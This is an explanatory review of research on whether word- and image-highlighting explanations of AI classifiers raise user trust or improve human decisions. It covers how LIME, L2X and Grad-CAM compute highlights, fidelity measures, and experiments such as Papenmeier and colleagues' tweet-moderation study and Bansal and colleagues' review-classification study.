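# Do highlighting explanations raise trust in AI systems that are already accurate?

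## What highlighting explanations show and what is meant by trust

A highlighting explanation marks the words or image regions that most influenced one output of an AI system. For example, a moderator might use a program that flags a post as offensive and colours four of its words. The label "offensive" is the output, and the colours show which words most influenced it. Developers have added such marks to systems that sort text and recognise images, hoping that people would trust good systems more readily and make better decisions with their help. Experiments disagree on whether the marks achieve this when the system is already accurate.

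Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, built the moderation program described above for an experiment on trust. The program relies on a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "offensive" and "not offensive". They took 4,324 tweets that all the human annotators had labelled the same way, half of them offensive. They trained the classifier on 80 per cent of the tweets and kept the rest as a test set. Accuracy is the share of the test set that the classifier labels as the annotators did. Their best classifier, a neural network, reached 0.97, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

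Accuracy describes a classifier's overall performance and doesn't explain why it assigned any single label. The coloured words apply to only one output, and a word that decided the label of one tweet may have little effect on the label of the next.

### How the marks are computed

The easiest case is a linear model, which holds one number, a weight, for every word in its vocabulary. Positive weights push towards "offensive" and negative ones push away from it. Take the invented sentence "you are a complete idiot today", and suppose that training has produced these weights:

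| Word | you | are | a | complete | idiot | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

The model adds the six weights to a fixed starting value, say −1.0, and gets 2.2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), turns that sum into a probability of 0.90, so the label is "offensive". A display with room for two marks colours the words with the largest positive weights, "idiot" and "complete". These marks involve no guesswork, because the model calculates the sum directly from the weights. The designer still has to choose which kinds of words to mark. This display leaves "today" plain, although it counted against the label more strongly than "you" counted for it. Some displays use a second colour for words that count against the label.

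A neural network has no such list. It processes words in combination, so the same word can strongly affect the output in one sentence and barely affect it in another. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) groups the methods for estimating a word's importance into several families. Some alter the input and observe how the output changes, some compute gradients (how fast the output changes as the input changes), and some fit a simple model that approximates the network around one case. Most of them work on a finished model without retraining it, which is a large part of their appeal.

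LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, combines altering the input with fitting a simple model. It proceeds as follows:

1. Delete randomly chosen words from the text, thousands of times over, to get a large set of damaged copies.
2. Run every copy through the model and record the probability that comes out.
3. Give each copy an importance according to how close it is to the original text.
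4. Fit a linear model to these results, with the presence or absence of each word as its inputs and a cap on how many words may have a weight other than zero.

LIME fits the linear model g that minimises the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z, where f(z) is the original model's probability for the copy and π(z) is the copy's closeness to the original. The explanation colours the words that keep a weight. Suppose a network gives "you are not an idiot" a low probability of being offensive. Copies without "not" will score much higher, so LIME will give "not" a large negative weight in this sentence, whatever effect the word has elsewhere. The linear model only approximates the real one. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the real model is strongly non-linear even close to the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

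Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, a method that moves much of the computation into a training stage. One neural network, the selector, learns to pick a fixed number of words from each text, and a second network learns to reproduce the original model's output from those words alone. The two train together, so the selector gets better at finding words from which the output can be recovered. The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the chosen words and the output, that is, how much knowing the words reduces uncertainty about the output. Mutual information cannot be computed directly here, so L2X maximises a lower bound supplied by the second network. Once trained, the selector needs a single pass per text, whereas LIME needs thousands of runs of the original model. Papenmeier and colleagues used L2X to choose the four coloured words for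 their neural network.

For images, the marks are usually a heatmap. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method of the same name for convolutional networks, a long-established design for image recognition. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds a stack of coarse grids, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they studied, and each grid is active where the network has detected some pattern, perhaps a pointed ear. For the class "cat", Grad-CAM computes how much the cat score would rise if the activity in each cell rose slightly. It averages these values over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero. The result, stretched over the photograph, is a patch of colour on the cat, blurred because the grid has only 196 cells. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the patch can locate the cat without making clear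 why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, and they combine Grad-CAM with a finer method that brings out the stripes. LIME can also handle images, by greying out patches of similar pixels where it would delete words from a text.

### Fidelity and plausibility

All these displays look much alike, whether or not the method has found the right words. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model used, and researchers also call a high-fidelity explanation faithful. The common test is to delete everything except the marked words, run the remainder through the model and see whether the output stays the same. In the worked example, "complete idiot" alone gives a sum of 2.3 and a probability of 0.91, so the label stays the same. If the display had coloured "are" and "today" instead, the probability would have dropped to 0.18 and the label would have flipped.

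Papenmeier and colleagues ran this test on their own highlights. The four words that L2X chose reproduced the neural network's label for 98 per cent of the test tweets, against a baseline of 74 per cent for four words drawn at random. The baseline is presumably high because half of the tweets are harmless, and most sets of four words from a harmless tweet look harmless too. Chen and colleagues got a similar result with film reviews averaging 231 words, where ten chosen words reproduced the model's label in over 90 per cent of cases. That is impressive compression, but L2X is trained on nearly the same task it is tested on, so a poor score would have been surprising.

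Keeping only the marked words catches one kind of failure. Imagine a tweet with two insults, of which the display marks one. That word alone is enough for the label, yet the label would survive without it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, therefore use a pair of measures. If m(x) is the model's probability for its chosen class given the full text x, and r stands for the marked words, then

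- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r), which should be close to zero or below it;
- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r), which should be large.

For the six-word sentence, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.91 = −0.01. Removing the two marked words lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.25, so comprehensiveness is 0.65. For real models tested on film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues measured an average comprehensiveness of 0.19 for LIME, against 0.06 for words ranked at random.

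Sun treats both measures as partial diagnostics, partly because removing words takes away useful context and leaves text unlike anything in the model's training data. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, rather than judge it simply faithful or unfaithful.

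Jacovi and Goldberg also insist on separating fidelity from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. They point out that people cannot judge fidelity by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that people perform better with the explanation does not establish fidelity either. They imagine a system that colours random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with coloured punctuation and would make better decisions, although the colouring does not reflect how the model reached its output.

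With real methods too, a designer who picks the display that looks most sensible can end up with the less faithful one. DeYoung and colleagues scored plausibility by comparing each method's ranking of words with the words human annotators had marked. On film reviews, attention weights (numbers inside some networks that govern how much each word contributes to the next step of processing) agreed with the annotators better than LIME did, at 0.42 against 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, at 0.19 against 0.13.

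### What the marks were for, and what counts as trust

The case for showing such marks to users goes back largely to Ribeiro and colleagues, who argued that people will not use a model or a prediction they do not trust, and that trust depends on understanding. In their example, a doctor sees a prediction of flu together with the symptoms that counted for it (sneezing, headache) and against it (no fatigue), and can compare these with medical knowledge. Selvaraju and colleagues likewise hoped that, when image classifiers perform about as well as people, explanations would establish "appropriate trust and confidence" in users.

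In the best-known early test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, and three did after seeing which image regions it relied on. This is good evidence that highlights can expose a faulty model to people who know what to look for, even though the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without highlights. It doesn't show how highlights affect trust in an accurate model.

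Experiments measure several kinds of trust separately. Self-reported trust is what people state in a questionnaire, such as the 19-item one that Papenmeier and colleagues used, which asks about the system's reliability and predictability, among other things. Behavioural trust, or reliance, is how far people follow the system's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how studies measure trust and reliance, treats the first as an attitude and the second as observable conduct. The two measures can differ because a person may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway.

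More reliance on a system is better only when the system is right. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its output when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Suppose that highlights lead a moderator to accept 90 of the program's labels in a batch of 100, up from 80. The highlights helped if the ten extra labels were correct and did harm if they were wrong, but the count of accepted labels is the same in both cases. Raees and Papangelis add that with a highly accurate system, a person who accepts everything will score well without having told right from wrong.

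### How experiments test an explanation

The standard design compares accuracy on the same set of cases under four arrangements: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's output, and the person with the output and an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is a careful example. In one of its tasks, crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. The researchers randomly assigned about 100 workers to each arrangement, and everyone saw the same reviews in the same order. Workers learned after each review whether they had been right. They earned money for every correct answer and could earn a bonus for exceeding 90 per cent accuracy. The AI was right 84 per cent of the time, so workers could not earn the bonus just by copying it.

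Comparing a person working alone with one who sees the AI's output measures the value of the advice, but only comparing the output alone with the output plus an explanation measures what the highlighting adds. Bansal and colleagues made this second comparison a stricter test by showing a confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right, whenever the AI assisted. Most classifiers can easily supply such a score, so an explanation should offer something beyond it.

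When judging AI assistance, it is easy to forget to compare it with the AI working alone. Lai and colleagues tested how well people spot fake hotel reviews, in a study that Bansal and colleagues include in a table of earlier work. Unaided people were 51.1 per cent accurate, people assisted by a program with highlights were 74.6 per cent accurate, and the program alone was 87.0 per cent accurate. Bansal and colleagues reserve the term complementary performance for a person and an AI together doing better than either does alone, so this result does not qualify.

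Few researchers run experiments of this kind, or any test on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract suggesting a test on people. The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had carried one out.

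The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" followed by words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", although "user study" is the field's usual term for such work. The abstracts of Papenmeier and colleagues and of Bansal and colleagues both use "user study" and none of the listed phrases. Suh and colleagues anticipate the objection, noting that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 per cent. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five had evaluated its method with users. By either estimate, most published methods have not been tested with their intended users.

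The existing tests vary in quality. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the result explainable, which measures plausibility rather than trust or the quality of decisions.

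## The view that accuracy earns trust and highlighting adds none

In their moderation experiment, Papenmeier and colleagues varied both how often the program was right and which words it highlighted. The results support the view that people trust a system because they see it get things right, and that highlighting adds nothing to that trust. When the system is already accurate, highlighting may even reduce trust, because it gives a satisfied user something new to disagree with.

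### The moderation experiment

The researchers recruited 327 people online and asked them to act as the administrator of a company's social media pages, with an audience aged 15 to 20. Participants first labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive without help. They then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets with the program's label on the screen. These were actually the same tweets, so the researchers could see whether anyone changed an answer. Participants then rated their agreement with the trust questionnaire's 19 statements from 1 to 5, and their average rating was their trust score. Three more statements asked how well they felt they understood the system. The researchers removed incomplete surveys and people who had failed an attention check, which left 286 participants.

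Each person saw only one of nine versions of the program, which combined three classifiers with three displays. The most accurate classifier was a neural network with an accuracy of 0.97. For the least accurate, the team trained the same network on reversed labels, so that it called nearly every harmless tweet offensive and vice versa, giving it an accuracy of 0.03. The middle one was a linear model whose accuracy fell to 0.76 when the team changed every positive weight to +1 and every negative weight to −1. In the invented sentence "you are a complete idiot today", the word "are" would then count as much as "idiot", and a majority of four words to two would determine the label.

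One display showed only the label. A second also coloured four "faithful" words, meaning words that had counted towards the label, and a third coloured four words picked at random from the tweet. L2X chose the faithful words for the two neural networks. For the linear model, the program picked four at random from the words that had counted towards the label, so it could colour "are" as readily as "idiot". That is faithful, since the two words counted equally, but it would look odd to most readers.

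These were the average trust scores:

| Accuracy of the classifier | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.76 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.03 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Every version of the 0.97 classifier scored higher on trust than every version of the 0.76 classifier, and the 0.03 classifier came last whatever it displayed. Highlights did not raise trust in any of the three. They lowered trust in the 0.97 classifier whether or not they were faithful, and in the 0.76 classifier only when they were random.

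Even the best version only reached the midpoint of the scale. The questionnaire may be partly responsible, because it also covers the system's developers, the person's familiarity with automated systems and their general readiness to trust them. Participants had little reason to feel strongly about the developers of a made-up product. Four coloured words can hardly affect answers on these other topics, so a fall of 0.3 in the overall average probably reflects a larger fall on the statements about the system itself.

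The researchers had not expected the drop. They had modelled the three displays on a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, in which someone asked to go first at a photocopier. People agreed more often when the request came with a reason, even an empty one, as long as the favour was small. If highlights worked the same way, faithful and random ones would have raised trust by about the same amount. For the accurate classifier, faithful and random highlights did score the same, but lower than the display with no highlights.

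### How firm the drop is

Papenmeier's (2019) master's thesis on the same experiment, *Trust in automated decision making*, gives the scores to three decimal places and the size of each group (30 to 38 people). In its statistical tests, the accurate classifier without highlights earned significantly more trust than any other version. Random highlights significantly lowered trust in the 0.76 classifier, while faithful ones left it unchanged. Highlighting made no significant difference to trust in the 0.03 classifier.

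The thesis uses a significance threshold of p = 0.05, which means that if highlights had no effect, a gap this large would turn up by chance less than one time in twenty. The published paper divides that threshold by nine, to about 0.0056, to account for the number of comparisons. For the main result, a rough check from the published means, standard deviations and group sizes gives a p of about 0.008 for faithful highlights on the accurate classifier and about 0.012 for random ones, so both would be significant at the thesis's threshold but not at the paper's. The check is a t-test, while the researchers used a test based on ranks, which could give somewhat different results. The evidence that random highlights harmed the 0.76 classifier is stronger, with a p of about 0.001 by the same check.

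An accidental imbalance in who saw mistakes makes the drop in trust more believable. The accurate classifier made at most one mistake in any set of 15 tweets, and 44 per cent of the people who used it saw none. Of the 34 people without highlights, 23 saw a mistake, compared with 14 of the 30 who had faithful highlights. The group without highlights still reported more trust, so seeing more mistakes cannot explain why the highlighted versions scored lower.

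Groups of about 32 people also make the experiment's findings of no effect less conclusive. Average trust in the 0.76 classifier stayed at 2.63 with faithful highlights, but the margin of error on that comparison is about a quarter of a point either way. At the stricter threshold, an experiment of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 points. It would probably have missed a rise of a fifth of a point in trust in this classifier.

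Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy influences trust more than explanations do. This is clearly true over the whole range they tested, where average trust without highlights rose by almost a point from the worst classifier to the best. But the worst classifier was wrong 97 per cent of the time, and nobody would knowingly deploy it. Between accuracies of 0.76 and 0.97, a range that real products might span, trust without highlights rose by 0.37. Adding faithful highlights to the accurate classifier lowered trust by almost as much, 0.31.

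With faithful highlights on both, the two better classifiers received almost the same trust scores, 2.68 and 2.63, although one mislabelled about one tweet in four and the other was hardly ever wrong. The gap closed because trust in the accurate classifier fell, while the weaker one had the same average with faithful highlights as without any. The scores therefore don't support Papenmeier's suggestion that a good explanation may have persuaded people to trust the weaker classifier. If that result holds up, it counts against highlights more than the drop itself does, because a display meant to help people recognise good systems made a good system harder to tell from a mediocre one.

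### Expectation mismatch

Papenmeier and colleagues attribute the drop to an expectation mismatch, a clash between what a person expects of a system and its actual output or explanation. They take the term from work by Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) on what makes people trust software assistants.

The explanation is roughly that people don't know how an unfamiliar classifier works, so they assume it reasons as a person would. If the program shows only a label, users can check only whether it matches their own, and with the accurate classifier it nearly always does. Highlighting gives them four words to check as well. These words come from statistical patterns in the training tweets, and some will be words that no human moderator would have picked. Each odd choice lowers users' trust, and because the labels are already right, the highlights can do little to make up for it.

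The classifier with 0.76 accuracy gives users three or four wrong labels in 15 tweets. Faithful highlights give users some idea why a label is wrong, which the researchers suggest could help trust. Random highlights don't, and they add nonsensical reasons to the wrong labels. Trust in the classifier with 0.03 accuracy is so low that highlighting odd words can hardly lower it further.

The ratings of predictability fit this account well. The best and worst classifiers are equally predictable, because the worst gives the opposite label to the best. A user who spotted the pattern could have reversed every label from the worst classifier and been right 97 per cent of the time. Yet without highlights, participants rated the worst classifier at 2.1 for predictability and the best at 3.2. People seem to have called the program predictable when it agreed with them.

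Other results fit this explanation less well. Random words should clash with a person's own reasons more often than faithful ones, so they should have lowered trust in the accurate classifier more, but both lowered it by the same amount. One possible reason is that the random words were often informative. An average tweet had 14 or 15 words, so a random four would include the most informative word more than a quarter of the time. In one of the study's ten sets of 15 tweets, the randomly chosen words were enough to reproduce the accurate classifier's label for 14 tweets, while in two other sets they were enough for only 8. Some people in the "random" group may therefore have seen highlights that made reasonable sense.

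The linear model raises a different difficulty. Its faithful highlights could give "are" the same colour as "idiot", which should put people off, yet they did no measurable damage to trust. The researchers suggest that hints about wrong labels perhaps made up for the odd highlights. But an account that can explain both a drop in trust and the absence of one needs separate evidence of how odd people found the highlighted words, and the survey had no question about this.

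Highlights did not improve people's sense of understanding either. On the three statements about understanding, users of the accurate classifier averaged 4.1 without highlights, 3.9 with faithful ones and 3.7 with random ones. For the worst classifier, the averages were 2.9 without highlights and 2.5 with either kind. The thesis's discussion reverses this last result, but its table is clear. Users of the accurate classifier felt they understood it best without highlights, as one would expect if a feeling of understanding comes from the absence of surprises.

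A direct test would highlight words that look right to a person but had no influence on the model, which the experiment did not do. If mismatch is what lowers trust, these plausible but unfaithful highlights should not lower it. If they did, the cause would have to be more general. For instance, any colouring might make people look harder at a program and find fault with it. Papenmeier and colleagues propose this test for future research.

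They also cite a 2008 study by Cramer and colleagues with a broadly similar result. It tested a program that recommends works of art. People who felt they understood the program trusted it more, but making it more transparent had no direct effect on trust. Cramer and colleagues suspected that transparency also shows people where a system falls short of what they want, and that this cancels out the benefit.

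Expectations depend on experience, so the results of a 2019 experiment may not hold today. Its classifier was a small network, and its participants had not spent years using chatbots that explain their answers in full sentences. People who have might find four coloured words more puzzling than the participants did, or might no longer expect software to reason as they do.

### What people learn by watching a system

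Experiments without any highlights support the first half of the view, that accuracy earns trust. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) distinguished stated accuracy, the figure a developer reports from a test set, from observed accuracy, how often the model is right on the cases a person sees. In large randomised experiments with laypeople, they measured trust by a questionnaire and by how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy depended on the accuracy people then observed.

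Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added the model's confidence score to the comparison. High or low confidence changed what people believed about the model's accuracy. But stated and observed accuracy generally had a larger effect on how willing people were to follow the model and how much they said they trusted it, especially once they had watched it perform. If a confidence score, which directly estimates how likely an output is to be right, affects trust less than a track record does, four coloured words might affect it even less. This is an inference, since neither study varied highlights.

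The participants in the moderation experiment had to judge the program's accuracy from 15 tweets, which is enough to tell 0.97 from 0.76 but not to detect finer differences. Users of the 0.97 classifier saw no more than one mistake, and a classifier with an accuracy of 0.90 has a better than even chance of doing as well over 15 tweets. Displaying the accuracy figure could give people much more information and would be easy to do, so it is a sensible baseline for judging highlights.

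An accuracy percentage also counts all mistakes equally. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025) starts from the observation that even small misclassifications can erode trust, particularly where the stakes are high. Little was at stake for people labelling tweets for an imaginary company. A hospital or a bank might lose its users' trust over one bad error that barely changes the accuracy figure, and those users may want to know the reason for the error more than the overall rate.

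The moderation task also suited the view because the annotators had agreed on every tweet, so most cases were probably easy. Participants had labelled every tweet themselves a few minutes before seeing the program's answer, so they could check it against their own judgement without the coloured words. The accuracy they observed was therefore much the same as the program's agreement with them. The result applies most directly to tasks like this, where users already have an answer, and less securely to tasks where they cannot tell whether the output is right.

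### Later experiments

*It's Complicated* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022), a larger study by the same group, tested three types of explanation on three classifiers of different accuracy with 959 participants. It again found that the effect of explanations on trust depends on how accurate the classifier is, and that people's stated trust and their behaviour can diverge. In the 2019 study, the clearest sign of this divergence was that people shown faithful highlights reported less trust in the accurate classifier but followed its wrong predictions more often, although very few of them had the chance to do so. The larger study therefore supports the general pattern of the first, but it does not justify a blanket rule that explanations lower trust or that they raise it.

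Other groups have often found that explanations have little effect on trust. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) compared confidence scores with local explanations, which each explain a single output. Confidence scores affected people's trust in the model's predictions, but explanations did not, whether the model's confidence was high or low. The paper contrasts this result with a study by Lai and Tan, in which explanations increased trust and the AI outperformed people by a wide margin. So at least one experiment on an accurate system has found a rise in trust, where Papenmeier and colleagues reported a drop. The difference between the two tasks may matter, because people can usually recognise an offensive tweet but do little better than chance at spotting a fake hotel review, the task in the work by Lai and colleagues described above.

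More recently, *The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI* examined the question in recruitment. Participants used a mock-up of a program that matches people with jobs, and the match contained a deliberate breach of trust. Different groups received different explanations of the breach, but the explanations had only a limited effect on trust in the program. Repairing trust after something has gone wrong is harder than what the highlights had to do in the moderation experiment, so this result is weak evidence about systems that are working well.

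The clearest opposing result comes from *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025). Its 213 participants worked with a system based on Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next when each trial takes a lot of time or money. The explanations were given as pictures, rules or ordinary language. Participants trusted the system more with an explanation than without one in all three formats, and trust did not differ significantly between formats. The trust questionnaire covers the same topics as the one in the moderation experiment, including reliability, predictability, familiarity and attitudes to the developers, so different definitions of trust are unlikely to explain the opposite results.

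Explanations may not have caused all of this rise. The study compares a baseline phase without explanations with a later phase that had them, so people may have grown used to the system. The questionnaire results give some support to this. Scores rose for familiarity and for propensity to trust, which is supposed to be a general trait that doesn't depend on what one program displays. Scores for understanding and predictability, which an explanation should improve first, did not rise significantly. However, scores for reliability and competence did rise. Explaining a suggested setting is also a different task from highlighting the words behind a label that the user can check at a glance. The result is evidence against the claim that no explanation can raise trust, but it does little to weaken the narrower claim that highlighting adds no trust when a classifier is already accurate.

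### What would follow for designers

Papenmeier concludes that if accuracy earns trust and explanations can only reduce it, a company that wants people to trust its system should make the system as accurate as possible and hide how it works. The thesis gives the example of two equally accurate classifiers, one that is fair and explains its outputs and another that discriminates against minorities and explains nothing. On this view, users would prefer the second. No participant faced that choice, so it remains a prediction, but it shows why a fall in trust is not always bad. If faithful highlights expose a real weakness in a classifier, people ought to trust it less. The moderation experiment could not establish whether the people who trusted the accurate classifier less had noticed such a weakness or had only found the highlighted words strange.

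## The view that highlighting does not improve decisions

Researchers who measured decisions have mostly found that highlights do not improve them. People usually decide better with an AI's output than without it, but adding highlights barely changes how often they are right. If highlights did improve decisions, a fall in reported trust would matter little, because a moderator who thinks less of the program but catches more of its mistakes is doing the job better.

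Most of the experiments behind this view date from 2019 to 2021 and used classifiers of that period, each trained for a single task. Work from 2025 and 2026, which pools many more results, shows at most a very small average benefit, with a hint that it may depend on whether people learn how their decisions turned out.

### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues tested 1,626 people on three tasks. The first was the beer-review task described above. In the second, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, and in the third, they answered multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

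Earlier researchers had usually paired people with an AI far more accurate than they were, so the best strategy was to copy it. Bansal and colleagues instead chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the 50 beer reviews, where unaided people in pilot studies had scored 87 per cent, on 84 per cent of the 50 book reviews, where they had scored 85, and on 65 per cent of the 20 test questions, where they had scored 67. If a person and an AI are about equally good but make different mistakes, each can correct the other, so a display that shows when to believe the AI should be especially useful.

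One of the groups that had the AI's help saw only its answer and confidence score. For the reviews, the other groups also saw one of these displays:

- highlights for one label, which coloured the words that counted most towards the AI's answer;
- highlights for both labels, which used a second colour for words that counted towards the opposite answer;
- adaptive highlights, which covered one label when the AI's confidence was above a threshold of about 89 per cent and both labels when it was below.

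LIME chose the words to highlight for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers had trained to classify reviews. Participants in the pilot had complained that some highlights made no sense, so the researchers added a group whose adaptive highlights a team member had picked by hand. Highlights did not suit the law questions, which often depend on how two statements relate, so the explanations for those were short written arguments.

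Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, later pooled these results with others. They list the following average accuracies, in per cent:

| What people saw | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 82 | 87.5 | 58 |
| Answer and confidence score | 89 | 90.5 | 69.5 |
| The same, with one answer explained | 88 | 92 | 68.5 |
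| The same, with two answers explained | 87.5 | 91 | 68 |
| The same, with adaptive highlights from LIME | 88 | 92 | – |
| The same, with adaptive explanations by a person | 89.5 | 91 | 70 |

Bansal and colleagues report a 2.2 per cent gain from the AI's advice on book reviews, slightly less than the table implies, so the decimals deserve little weight.

Every group that had the AI's help did better than both the AI alone and people alone, which is known as complementary performance. But people achieved this with just the confidence score, and no form of explanation significantly improved on it. On beer reviews, accuracy was 0.89 with the confidence score only and 0.88 with highlights for one label. A rough calculation from the spread of scores gives that difference a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points either way, so highlights are unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than half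 a point. This is much stronger evidence of no benefit than the moderation experiment provided on trust.

Highlights that more people found useful did not improve decisions either. On beer reviews, 53 per cent of people rated the hand-picked highlights useful, against 38 per cent for the adaptive highlights from LIME. On book reviews, the figures were 50 and 40 per cent. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly on either task, so a designer who relied only on people's preferences would have overestimated how much the hand-picked highlights helped.

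### Why the averages hardly moved

The averages are flat because two opposite effects offset each other. On beer reviews and the law test, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer agreed with the AI more often. They did slightly better than people who saw only the AI's confidence when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong.

Suppose highlights persuade someone to accept one more correct label and one more wrong label in the batch of 50 beer reviews. The person's total score stays the same, but the AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8, so they have missed one of eight chances to correct it. If the person is there to catch the AI's mistakes, this is a loss that overall accuracy doesn't show.

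Book reviews were the exception, as highlights for one label improved accuracy by 5 per cent on the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on books. After seeing a few obvious errors, participants may have learned to discount its advice, including the highlights. Their own accounts fit this explanation, since 30 per cent of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23 per cent for beer reviews and 11 per cent for the law test. But the tasks differed in other ways too, so the explanation is a guess.

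The researchers designed the adaptive highlights to prevent over-reliance by also marking words that supported the other label whenever the AI's confidence was low. On both sets of reviews, the 25 cases below the confidence threshold included seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People who saw highlights for both labels agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly. The other 18 low-confidence answers were correct, so anyone who became generally more suspicious would reject good advice along with bad. To gain anything, people had to know which seven answers to reject, and the highlights apparently didn't help them identify those.

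Few participants seem to have used the highlights to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues coded 409 written accounts of how people had used the AI's help. Among those who mentioned using the highlights, 27 per cent on beer reviews and 32 per cent on book reviews said the colours let them read faster, while only 17 per cent said they used them to judge the AI's reasoning. Faster reading could help a moderator with thousands of posts to read, but the team measured only accuracy.

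They also point out that their screen showed the AI's answer before participants had formed their own. This encourages anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Highlights might be more useful to someone who has already decided and is looking for a reason to reconsider. The participants were also crowd workers doing short tasks, and professionals who know their subject may use the same display differently.

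### Fake hotel reviews and toxic comments

In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, described earlier, people with the program's help were more than 23 percentage points more accurate than people without it. That gain can't be credited to highlights alone, because it includes whatever people gained from being told the program's answer.

A 2020 follow-up by Lai, Liu and Tan also had no group that saw the program's label without highlights. According to Schemmer and colleagues' figures, people without the program's help averaged 60.4 per cent, and those who saw its label with highlights averaged 72.3 per cent. Those who also had written guidelines and a statement of the program's accuracy averaged 74.0 per cent. The label could account for all or only part of the 12-point gain between the first two groups.

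Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) did include a group that saw only the label, on a task close to the moderation example. About 80 people in each group judged whether online comments were toxic. Schemmer and colleagues give the average accuracies as 54.4 per cent without help, 52.5 per cent with the program's label alone, and between 51.8 and 52.6 per cent with the label and highlights. Accuracy differed little whether the program coloured all the toxic passages, only the worst passage or single words.

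With the highlights, people missed more toxic comments but wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. Carton and colleagues suspected that people were focusing on the coloured text and neglecting the rest. If so, the speed that some of Bansal and colleagues' participants valued has a drawback, because someone who reads only the coloured words will miss whatever the program missed.

### Rules and lists of reasons

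Other brief explanations have also disappointed. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested "anchors", which are rules that name enough facts about a case to settle the AI's answer whatever the other facts are. An invented example is "under 25 and more than three previous arrests". Like a highlight, an anchor picks out the parts of one input that mattered most, but it is also meant to show that those parts were enough to settle the answer.

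People used the AI to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person's income was above a certain level. These were the average accuracies, as Schemmer and colleagues list them:

| Task | No AI | AI's answer | AI's answer and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 63.7 | 63.9 | 60.0 |
| Income | 64.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |

Alufaisan and colleagues concluded that the AI's answers generally helped and that the evidence for an extra benefit from explanations was inconclusive. They ruled out two common causes of such a result, since the experiment was large enough to detect a useful effect and people's accuracy was well short of perfect. One possible reason is that the rules gave people too much to take in.

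The income task, like the hotel-review experiments, shows how explanations can be credited with gains that came from the AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 64 to 73 per cent, and without the middle column a researcher would have attributed all nine points to "explainable AI". Six of them came with the answer alone. By Schemmer and colleagues' calculation, the remaining three could be due to chance, whereas the fall of nearly four points on reoffending is too large for that. Two tasks that moved in opposite directions are a poor basis for any general claim that rules help or harm.

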